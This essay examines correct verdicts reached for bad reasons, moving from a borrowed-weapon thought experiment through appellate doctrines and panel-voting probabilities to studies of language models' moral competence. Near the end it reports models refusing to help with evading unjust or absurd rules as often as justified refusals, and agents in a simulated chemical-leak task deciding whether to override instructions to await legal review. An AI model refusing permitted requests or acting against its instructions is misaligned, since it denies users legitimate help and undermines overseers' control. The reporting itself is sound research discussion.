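Suppose a borrower keeps a weapon because he wants it for himself, because he sees that its owner is mad and dangerous, or both. Imagining the owner calm and sober shows whether greed alone would have been enough to make him keep it. To learn whether the danger alone would have been enough, one has to imagine that the owner is still mad but the weapon is rusty and of no use to the borrower.

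If he would keep the weapon in both cases, his act is overdetermined. He gets credit on the fitness report model but not on the battle citation model, while Herman would ask which motive he acted on. On the weighing approach, his greed may count against him more than the shopkeeper's wish for profit does, because there is something wrong with wanting to keep a friend's property but not with wanting an honest profit.

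A third case tests which motive comes first. Suppose the mad owner offers him money to give the weapon back. If he would accept slightly more than it is worth, the danger is enough to make him keep it only while he has nothing to gain by returning it. For Simmons's Kant, a man with that principle deserves no credit even on the day he keeps the weapon. Isserow would say that nobody has offered him any money, so his price matters only for what it reveals about his motives today. It should therefore matter how high the price is. If he would return the weapon for the cost of a drink, the danger can hardly have mattered to him. If he would return it only for a fortune, he may care about the danger a good deal, and his willingness to give it up for that much money is a separate fault.

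His verdict and his act may also deserve different assessments. The danger might convince him that he should keep the weapon, while greed is what makes him keep it. He then knows what he ought to do but, like Kant's shopkeeper, does it out of self-interest. Or greed might have led him to look for an excuse, and he then noticed that the owner was dangerous. If the danger is what convinced him, he was no luckier than a man who learns something because he happens to look out of the window at the right moment. But someone who is looking for an excuse tends to stop when he finds one, so he may never have weighed the danger against the owner's claim to the weapon.

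## How courts treat a correct ruling with a faulty argument

A judge can also reach the correct result for a bad reason. When the losing side appeals, a higher court has to decide whether a correct result is enough to uphold the ruling. American courts usually hold that it is when they review a lower court's ruling, but not when they review a decision that the law left to a government agency.

### The tipsy coachman

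In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Lee v. Porter* (1879), two creditors claimed the same money. One of them appealed but did not send the higher court the documents that the trial judge had seen. Justice Bleckley explained that the court needed them because many steps in the judge's reasoning might be defective "and still its ultimate conclusion be correct". The human mind, he wrote, often "finds the truth when wholly unable to find the way that leads to it". He quoted Oliver Goldsmith's lines about a man whose conduct was right though his argument was wrong: "The coachman was tipsy, the chariot drove home." The court dismissed the appeal because the documents were missing, so it never found out whether the trial judge had been right for the wrong reason.

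A judge who gives a faulty argument might reach the correct ruling by luck, or by a reliable instinct, much as a tipsy coachman might get home because his horses know the way. Lord Mansfield's advice to the colonial governor assumed something like reliable instinct. An appeal court doesn't have to decide which it was, because once it has found a good argument for the ruling, it no longer needs to trust the judge.

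The law firm Carlton Fields' *New Twists On Florida's 'Tipsy Coachman' Doctrine* traces how the verse became a rule in Florida. The Florida Supreme Court quoted it in 1963, an appeal judge named Cowart used the label "tipsy coachman" in a 1984 dissent, and the Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1999, in a case about a parade. According to Nakamura's *Dade County School Board v. Radio Station WQBA*, a Miami radio station had arranged for a school band to carry the school board's banner, and the board had agreed to cover claims arising from its participation. In 1997 an appeal court, in *Dade Co. Sch. Bd. v. Radio Station WQBA*, upheld an award against the board while recognising that common-law indemnity, a duty to reimburse someone that doesn't depend on a contract, could not support it. On review, the Florida Supreme Court said that a right result reached for the wrong reasons should stand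 if "there is any basis which would support the judgment in the record".

Florida courts still use the rule, sometimes very briefly. In *Malachite at Sapphire Lakes Condo Association 2, LLC v. Secretary of Housing* (2024), Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal upheld a ruling in one paragraph that quoted the rule and cited a federal statute about when people can sue the government over property.

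The rule favours whoever won at trial. *To Err Is Human* explains that a party who wants an appeal court to reverse a ruling must normally have given the trial judge a chance to correct the mistake, but that this requirement does not necessarily apply to arguments for upholding the ruling. But according to Carlton Fields, one Florida court was reluctant to consider an argument that the winner first made at the oral hearing, because the other side would have only a few minutes to answer it.

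When an appeal court upholds a ruling with a new argument, that argument also has to be sound. In *The Butler Tetralogy*, Herb and Kanoff describe a long dispute between business partners. Butler claimed that Yusem had misled him fraudulently and negligently. The trial judge rejected both claims for lack of "due diligence", a defence that Yusem had never raised. An appeal court upheld this by treating it as a finding that Butler had not justifiably relied on what Yusem told him. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in 2010. Fraudulent misrepresentation does not require justifiable reliance, so its absence could not defeat that claim. Negligent misrepresentation does require it, but the trial judge's findings did not show that Butler had failed to prove his case. The court sent both claims back to the trial judge to decide.

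A more basic limit is that an appeal court may refuse to uphold a ruling on grounds that depend on a decision the trial judge never made. In the Florida Sixth District Court of Appeal's *Caballero Quinones v. Wilder* (2026), a trial judge had excluded some testimony for reasons that did not justify it. The sheriff argued that the judge could instead have relied on a rule allowing courts to exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The appeal court refused to uphold the exclusion on this basis because the trial judge had never weighed one against the other. It ordered a new trial, although another Florida appeal court had ruled differently in two earlier cases.

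### A decision that only the agency could make

The leading case on this limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company that owned utilities needed approval to reorganise from the Commission, the federal agency that regulates investment markets. While the Commission was considering the plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. Other preferred shareholders would receive shares in the new company, but the Commission ordered the managers to give up the shares they had bought in return for the purchase price plus 4 per cent interest. It found no dishonesty and said it was simply applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust.

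The Supreme Court held that the courts had laid down no principle forbidding these purchases. The Commission then offered a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations had taught it how much control managers have over the process, and that this justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad powers to protect investors, but pointed out that the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. Justice Frankfurter wrote that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment."

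He contrasted this with an appeal from a lower court, where the higher court must uphold the decision if the result is correct, even if the reasons are wrong. It would be wasteful to send the case back just to have the lower court make the same decision again. A judge who applies the law to established facts is supposed to reach the result that the law requires, much as Hart's scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule. The higher court can work out that result for itself, so it can replace the judge's argument with a better one.

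But Congress had asked the Commission to decide what was "fair and equitable", and more than one decision could have been lawful. The Commission was like Dworkin's sergeant when he is free to pick any five men. If he picks them for a bad reason, a better reason for picking the same men can't show that they were the correct five. Someone would have to choose again, and Congress had given that job to the Commission.

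The important difference is therefore between kinds of decision, not simply between courts and agencies. Frankfurter noted that an appeal court cannot make a necessary finding of fact that the jury has not made. Conversely, a court may not need to send a case back to an agency if the law required the agency to do what it did.

*Chenery* is compatible with the view that a verdict's correctness doesn't depend on the judge's reasons. The Court held that the Commission's order could not stand on the grounds the Commission had given, not that the managers deserved the same treatment as everyone else. When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947, the Commission had again refused to let the managers share equally, and this time the Court upheld its decision. Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* explains that Justice Murphy thought the new order had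 avoided the main error of the first.

### Is it worth making an agency decide again?

The managers were no better off in 1947 than before the first ruling. Justice Black had predicted something like this in his 1943 dissent, which two other justices joined. He thought the Commission's reasons were already clear enough and that the Court was only requiring it "to use more words". He also feared that demands for detailed findings would let judges interfere with policy while appearing to review only the agency's reasoning.

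This criticism is strong if agencies nearly always make the same decision again. But the Commission might have reconsidered once it had to defend its rule as its own policy and could no longer attribute it to the courts. It reached the same decision the second time, but that doesn't show it was certain to.

*Chenery Unmasked* argues more generally that the rule is too absolute, because it is sometimes sensible to uphold a decision for a reason thought of afterwards. Courts have noticed this and often "cheat" on the rule, which makes the law confusing. The article recommends that courts openly ask whether accepting the later reason would be reasonable. It says they are free to do so because judges invented the rule and the Constitution does not require it.

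Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, disagrees that discretion alone can explain *Chenery*. He points out that courts regularly uphold federal laws for reasons Congress never stated, although Congress has much more discretion than any agency. Stack argues instead that agencies use power delegated by Congress, and that the Constitution allows this delegation only if an agency must state its grounds for using the power. This requirement ensures that accountable officials have accepted those grounds, and that the agency's lawyers did not just make them up in court.

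The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the problem in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications. It then rejected applications for products with dessert, candy and fruit flavours without considering the plans. The FDA argued that this error was harmless because it had later examined essentially the same kinds of plan from other companies and still rejected their applications.

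A lower court had said that it could excuse an agency's error only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court thought this was too strict. If many findings support a decision and only one is unsound, for example, it may be pointless to send the decision back. But the Court doubted that it is always enough for an agency to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. It quoted Judge Henry Friendly's view that a court should generally send a decision back even if there is a strong possibility that better reasoning would lead to the same result. The Court told the lower court to reconsider the question. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) notes that the Court did not try to give a complete answer.

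The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, in Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*, wants courts to forgive more errors of this kind. He doubts that this would make agencies careless, since an official would be foolish to count on lawyers rescuing a bad decision years later. His argument is persuasive in the FDA's case, because the FDA itself had judged similar plans inadequate. It is weaker in the original *Chenery* case, where the Commission had not yet made the judgement its lawyers wanted the Court to uphold.

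### How often false findings lead to a correct ruling

Suppose the owner of the borrowed weapon sues the borrower for keeping it. The borrower is liable only if he had agreed to return it by that day (P) and the owner was sane when he asked for it (Q). P and Q are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so the four possible combinations are equally likely. The judge gets each question right with probability p, independently of whether she gets the other right.

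| What is true | Correct ruling | When the judge rules incorrectly | Chance of a correct ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Liable | She is wrong about either | p² |
| Only P | Not liable | She is right about P and wrong about Q | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Only Q | Not liable | She is wrong about P and right about Q | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Neither | Not liable | She is wrong about both | 1 − (1 − p)² |

The four chances add up to 2 + 2p², so on average the judge rules correctly with chance (1 + p²)/2. Both of her findings are right with chance p², in which case the ruling must be correct. At least one is wrong with chance 1 − p², and the ruling is then still correct half the time.

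If p is 0.7, then 74.5 per cent of her rulings are correct, but she gets both findings right only 49 per cent of the time. The other 25.5 per cent of rulings are correct despite at least one false finding. It would be too harsh to call them all accidental, however, because the false finding does not always matter:

- In 10.5 per cent of all rulings, she correctly finds that one condition was not met and wrongly finds that the other was. Her mistake plays no part in the ruling.
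- In another 10.5 per cent, she finds that neither condition was met and is right about only one. She has one good ground for her ruling and one bad one.
- In the remaining 4.5 per cent, both findings are false. For example, she finds that the owner was sane but that there was no agreement, when in fact there was an agreement and the owner was mad.

The last figure is (1 − p)²/2, since she is wrong about both questions with probability (1 − p)² and rules correctly in half of those cases. These rulings best fit the definition of accidentally correct, because nothing in her reasons bears on why the borrower should win. An appeal court would not normally uphold these rulings under the tipsy coachman rule. It would need a finding that the owner was mad, and Carlton Fields reports that the rule does not apply when the trial court has not made the findings that the new argument depends on.

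Checking only whether a judge's rulings are correct therefore makes her seem better at finding facts than she is. A judge who tossed a coin for each question would rule correctly 62.5 per cent of the time but get both findings right only 25 per cent of the time.

The overall figure also combines two kinds of ruling that differ in accuracy. The borrower is liable only if both conditions were met, and the judge holds him liable only if she finds that both were, so a ruling against him is correct only if both findings are. All her lucky rulings, meaning those that are correct despite a mistaken finding, are therefore in his favour. When p is 0.7, about 83 per cent of her rulings for the borrower are correct, but only 49 per cent of her rulings against him are.

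A false finding can also lead to a wrong ruling in a later case. Suppose the judge who thought the owner was sane hears another case, about a second weapon that someone had clearly agreed to return to him. If she still thinks he is sane, she will rule in his favour, and this time nothing will cancel out her mistake.

### Three judges and two ways to vote

It might seem that a panel of judges would solve the problem. But suppose three judges hear the owner's case and reach these conclusions:

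| Judge | Was there an agreement? | Was the owner sane? | Is the borrower liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The borrower is liable if the judges vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, but not if they vote only on the outcome. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

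In *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz conclude that voting by issue is always better than voting by outcome for reaching the truth for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, voting by issue is still usually better, but voting by outcome is sometimes better.

If each of the three judges is 70 per cent reliable, the majority is right about a given question 78.4 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), as with the three independent voters on moral questions. When the panel votes issue by issue, it is as accurate as a single judge who is 78.4 per cent reliable. The second row below shows the results of the earlier formulas with p = 0.784.

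When the judges vote on the outcome, each judge's vote has a 0.49 chance of being correct if the borrower is liable, 0.79 if only one condition was met, and 0.91 if neither was. The chance that at least two of the three judges vote correctly is then about 0.485, 0.886 and 0.977 in those three cases. Averaging over the four situations gives the first figure in the last row. The second figure in that row is the chance that at least two judges are right about both questions.

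| Who decides | Correct ruling | Correct for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 74.5% | 49% |
| Three judges, voting by issue | 80.7% | 61.5% |
| Three judges, voting by outcome | 80.9% | 48.5% |

Judges who vote by outcome reach the correct ruling only slightly more often than judges who vote by issue. But judges who vote by issue are much more likely to get both the ruling and the facts right. By that measure, three judges who vote by outcome do slightly worse than one judge alone.

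*Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's work, gives a simple proof that voting by issue gets both questions right whenever voting by outcome does, and sometimes when it doesn't. If most of the judges are right about both questions, then most are right about the first and most are right about the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because the first and second judges may be right about one question and the first and third about the other, so that only the first judge is right about both.

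Voting by outcome gains its small advantage from mistakes that happen to lead to the correct ruling. These mistakes help most when the panel is small, its members are not very reliable, and the conditions for liability are rarely met. The advantage soon disappears in larger groups. With 101 judges of the same ability, voting by issue would almost always produce the correct ruling, while voting by outcome would do so only about 85.5 per cent of the time. When a borrower is liable, a judge who is 70 per cent reliable on each question will recognise it only 49 per cent of the time, and adding more such judges doesn't help.

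Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that the comparison of reasons is unfair because it counts voting by outcome as a failure whenever no majority of the judges agrees on both questions. They suggest that judges could instead vote for a complete account of the case, such as "there was an agreement, but the owner was mad", and the account with the most votes would win. If the first judge breaks ties, a panel of three would get both questions right about 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for voting by outcome and 61.5 per cent for voting by issue. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that voting by issue beats every other method that isn't biased towards a particular answer, as long as each judge is right more often than not, though they add that its advantage over voting for complete accounts is often small.

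Whether a group is right for the right reasons matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose a city council refuses to build a harbour because it thinks the harbour would lose money. It later learns that the harbour would have been profitable but would have badly damaged a marine reserve. Its decision was still correct, and the mistake may not matter much. But if an employer turns down an unsuitable applicant for a bad reason, the applicant may be able to challenge the decision. An editor may also stop using a referee who recommends rejecting a weak paper because of an error it doesn't contain.

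Voting by issue makes a panel's reasons easier to challenge, because the panel must take a public position on each issue. It also lets judges manipulate the result. A judge who thinks there was an agreement but the owner was mad may fear that her colleagues will find him sane. If she also votes, against her own view, that there was no agreement, she gives the borrower a second chance to win.

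## What a language model's correct moral answers show

When judges vote issue by issue, anyone who doubts their ruling can search their findings for a mistake. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will also give reasons for a moral verdict if asked. But those reasons are just more text the model generates, and they may have played no part in producing the verdict.

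Developers usually train a language model in two stages. First they train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. This text contains many arguments about right and wrong, so a model that predicts it well can also predict what people would say about a moral question. They then train the model to give answers that human raters, or another model standing in for them, prefer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, point out that this second stage rewards answers that mention human rights, universal principles and the prevention of harm, whether or not the model has absorbed the principles behind the words.

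Suppose someone describes the case of the borrowed weapon to a model, and it answers that the borrower should not return the weapon. The verdict is correct, but several processes could have produced the same answer, word for word. Plato's example appears in many books, so the model may be repeating what others have written, like the copier. Its training may have led it to advise against handing anyone a weapon, like the loan-denier, who would keep the weapon from a sane owner too. Or it may have based its answer on the owner's madness, as the weigher did.

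In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, an early system trained on a large collection of ordinary people's verdicts about everyday situations. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, accept that Delphi modelled common moral intuitions well, but they deny that this amounts to competence in ethics. They compare it to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions, and so reproduces popular mistakes such as the belief that multiplying a number always makes it bigger. They also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, in which language models scored better than people on a set of ethics questions but made basic mistakes that people rarely make. Albrecht's team could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing anything morally important.

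### Performance and competence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a proposal by Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, for testing models more thoroughly. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that the proposal's main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May mentioned studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. He thinks these preferences are evidence of performance, and that researchers who inferred from them that models have moral expertise assumed too much.

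Competence in this sense requires less than moral understanding as Hills defines it, because it doesn't require the ability to explain a verdict. Mill's colonial governor could have been competent even though his explanations were worthless. A model could also give excellent explanations without being competent.

A language model's correct moral answer may merely mirror its training data, and nobody can tell this from the answer alone, according to the news report *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem". A grammar teacher has the same problem with Aristotle's pupil, who writes a faultless sentence from dictation. The teacher can solve it by asking for a new sentence. The first of the proposed tests is similar, since it gives models moral cases that are unlikely to be in their training data.

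The second kind of test changes the details of a case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie is part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should change when the surprise party is added but stay the same when only the day changes.

Testing cases in pairs makes it harder for a program to score well by guessing or by always giving the same answer. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of questions about whether to return a borrowed weapon, with the owner mad in one version and calm in the other. A program that always answers "keep it" gets half the questions right, and so, on average, does a program that answers at random. If passing a pair requires getting both versions right, the first program passes none and the second passes about a quarter. A program that detects the owner's state of mind and knows why it matters could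 pass them all.

### The father who donates sperm to his son

The proposal's best-known example is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would raise a child who was genetically his half-sibling. Nobody has sex with a relative, and the donor need not be related to the child's mother, though the plan sounds like incest. According to the news report, the researchers think that a model which rejects the plan simply as incest is probably matching patterns.

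The verdict alone shows little about whether a model has passed, so the reason given for it matters too. A thoughtful person might object to the plan because the son could feel unable to refuse his father, or because the child might find the truth distressing, so advising against it is not necessarily a failure. A model might also fail even if it approves of the plan, because it might approve of anything that happens in a clinic.

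In their lecture slides *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb turn the example into a pair of cases. In both, a man does not know he is infertile, and his father agrees to help the man's wife conceive. In one, the father insists on having sex with her and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows about it and consents. A program that condemned whatever resembled incest would condemn both.

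But this pair changes the sex, the secrecy and the setting at once. A program that approved whenever the words "licensed" and "consent" appeared would tell the two versions apart without responding to anything important. Changing one thing at a time would be more informative. For example, the father could donate at the clinic while the wife keeps it from her husband. This version involves no sex, but the husband is still deceived about his own child, so a competent model should still object.

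Publication also makes the example less useful for testing newer models. Articles and lectures now discuss it, so a newer model's training data may include both the case and the recommended answer. Researchers who want to rule out copying have to keep inventing cases.

### Cases that someone has already tidied up

Most tests have not tried to do this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethics. Of these, 66 used cases fixed in advance, and 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of volunteers. All but one tested verdicts, while 33 asked for justifications, 23 tested whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case, and three tested whether they could tell when they needed more information. Only one of the papers gave models a raw stream of information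 and left them to find what mattered in it.

One objection to reference answers is that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. This is a serious problem for tests about euthanasia or eating meat, but a less serious one for questions such as whether to return a weapon to an owner who has gone mad, because almost everyone agrees on the answer.

The usual test case shows the model much of what is morally relevant. Its author has left out irrelevant details, chosen morally loaded words such as "steal" and "betray", and ended with a question about what to do. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this helps. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025 twelve published cases, and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Members of the public answered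 the same questions. Then 590 other people, who didn't know who or what had written the answers, chose the better of each pair on each point.

None of the six models did significantly worse than humans on any point, and four did significantly better at identifying relevant features. The second experiment used twelve unpublished cases. The researchers had removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features, including two that had done better in the first experiment.

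The differences are modest, though the reversal is striking. The published figures imply that the judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. The second set of cases was new and cluttered, so the models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory, because the clutter got in the way, or both.

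Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the judges did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the public's. Ordinary people may be as good as philosophers at this task, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better analysis. If the judges were unable to do so, their ratings of the models are also less reliable.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of clutter separately from that of novelty in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 cases and made cluttered versions by adding irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an old chat conversation. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each version, then compared the lists using software that measures similarity of meaning. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed,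 but the content of the lists stayed much the same for all eight models.

This is good evidence that recent models can find the relevant features of a written case among distractions. It doesn't quite show that the listed features are the right ones, since a model that made the same mistake in both versions would also score highly. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to support the list. One of the researchers, the philosopher Seth Lazar, admits in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones, though he reports that the distractions completely disrupted one very small model's answers.

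### When an irrelevant story changes the answer

A model can list the right features and still choose for some other reason. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material affects a model's choices. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One story might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They placed each before unrelated moral questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run accident, and measured how likely the model was to choose the act that followed a common moral rule.

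Such influences affect people too. In some experiments, people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. The models' answers shifted in the same direction, and unpleasant stories produced the fewest rule-following choices. The effect was largest on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Unpleasant stories made it more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the rule-following act, even in cases with an obvious answer. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, often showed no significant effect.

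Mood explains only part of Llama's result. Every kind of story made it less likely to follow the rule, even the pleasant ones, and unpleasant stories were not much more than 10 points worse than neutral ones for any model. So most of the drop seems to come from having any story in front of the question. The models also had to answer this set of questions immediately, with "A" or "B", and might have done better if they could first write down what mattered. That could explain why clutter had so little effect on the lists in the 2026 test.

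Even the layout of a question can change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply.

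*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) tested nine leading models as agents, which could take actions as well as give advice. In one of three simulated jobs, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The model can enter a code to intervene or leave the decision to a human.

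The researchers worded the scenario in five ways without changing any relevant fact, and varied the harm in five steps, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. Across the three jobs, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points.

If intervening was correct at that level of harm, a model like this would be correct with the first wording only in the way that Eleanor is correct about meat. She would have believed whichever friend she asked, and the model would have done the opposite if someone had phrased the same facts differently.

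Libert and colleagues designed the scenarios so that both choices were defensible, but the model's choice followed the wording, which is no reason for either option, rather than varying at random. This makes its inconsistency harder to defend than that of a sergeant who may pick any five men and picks a different five the next day. The researchers also included versions with a clear answer, for example by having the manager authorise the intervention. No model met all their conditions for consistent behaviour across the three jobs.

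They conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Their results don't support so broad a conclusion, because the 99-point shift was the largest, not a typical one. Their finding that success in one job didn't predict success in another is more useful to anyone who wants to rely on a model. A model's good record in customer service is therefore little evidence that it will handle a chemical leak well.

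### When a relevant change makes no difference

Some models have the opposite fault of giving the same answer when the morally important facts change. Lazar describes an experiment in which people asked models for help in getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would have harmed nobody. In others the model would clearly have been justified in refusing. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, and xAI's Grok helped in both. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude distinguished between them better.

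The GPT models were therefore correct about most of the legitimate rules, but only in the way that the loan-denier is correct about the weapon. Someone who tested them only on legitimate rules would have thought them excellent judges of when to refuse, and would have thought the same of Grok after testing it only on absurd rules.

A model can also respond to several relevant facts but weigh them strangely. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer 2026) compared models with people on which of several patients should receive a kidney. The models prioritised very different attributes from people, oversimplified the choice and showed little of the indecision that people express when there is no clear answer. Such a model will still agree with people whenever both ways of weighing the facts favour the same patient, so its agreement in easy cases is a poor guide to what it will do in hard ones. Counting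 a judge's correct rulings similarly overestimates how often her findings are correct.

### Asking models to write the marking scheme

Researchers can look beyond a model's verdicts by marking its analysis. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each. A criterion might be that the answer considers everyone the decision affects. Another model checks the answer against each criterion. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. MINT Lab concludes that models have learned to give inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

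Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this is too pessimistic. The philosophers had written marking schemes, while the models had written essays, and a good essay on a dilemma doesn't mention every consideration that someone might think relevant. Nobody had marked philosophers' essays in the same way, so nobody knows whether 70 per cent is a good score. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked seven models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how much of the philosophers' schemes theirs captured.

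| Model | Marking scheme | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three were leading models, and their marking schemes covered between 84 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' considerations. This is strong evidence against the idea that models score badly because they can't identify what is morally relevant. The models also included many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Even in 100 cases chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, the models contributed 2.26 extra considerations for every one that only the philosophers had included. However, almost half of the models' extra considerations were about practical wisdom or how to frame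 the answer, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and Zhu and Lazar admit that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

The last four rows, which are for small models, are harder to interpret. These models were about 15 percentage points behind the leading ones on open answers but only about 3 points behind on marking schemes. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge and mainly lack the ability to organise it into an answer. This is plausible, since small models have also learned from a great deal of text in which people say what matters in a dilemma.

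But it may also show that the marking-scheme test is easy. Many criteria apply to almost any dilemma, such as considering the people affected, respecting their choices and acknowledging uncertainty. A model could write these down without paying much attention to the case. One could check this by measuring how much of the philosophers' scheme for one dilemma is covered by a model's scheme for a different dilemma. A score of 86 per cent on matching dilemmas would be much less impressive if mismatched ones scored 70 per cent than if they scored 20.

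Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the table, captured 81 per cent of what philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma. Yet in the other experiment irrelevant stories affected it more than any other model, and reading one made it far less likely to choose an obviously better act. The two experiments used different cases, but together they suggest that a model can produce a good list of moral considerations without those considerations controlling its choices. The same is true of people, such as the hedge fund manager who can explain why his price rise would be wrong but still plans to go through with it.

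Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. Each criterion was supposed to reflect what most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of them did not. After models rewrote those criteria, the average score for open answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model, then scored 89.0 per cent, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Either small models analyse dilemmas about as well as large ones, or the new criteria are too general to show the difference.

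The reanalysis gives good reason to reject the most pessimistic interpretation of MoReBench, but it provides much less evidence about moral competence. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't show whether models reach their verdicts for the right sort of reasons, and that a model could do well on their test and still fail in a messier setting.

### The reasons a model writes down

A model's competence would be much easier to judge if the reasons it gave were reliably the ones that produced its answers. Kasat and colleagues examined whether models' choices match their stated reasoning. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including that of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife. They had another model classify the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through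 respect for social rules, to universal principles.

About 86 per cent of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers, which they call "moral ventriloquism". For most models, the stated reasons broadly matched the choices. The statistical association between the two was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons from the top stages for choices that the researchers thought more typical of the middle ones.

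This mismatch is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person may refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, and another because she thinks everyone should respect property. The refusal doesn't belong to either stage. It also isn't suspicious in itself that models write about principles, since a moral philosopher would too.

Comparing a model's general values with its particular verdicts avoids this difficulty. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The values that the models endorsed in the abstract accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in their verdicts about concrete cases, compared with between 17 and 38 per cent for people. Even people's values therefore left most of the variation unexplained.

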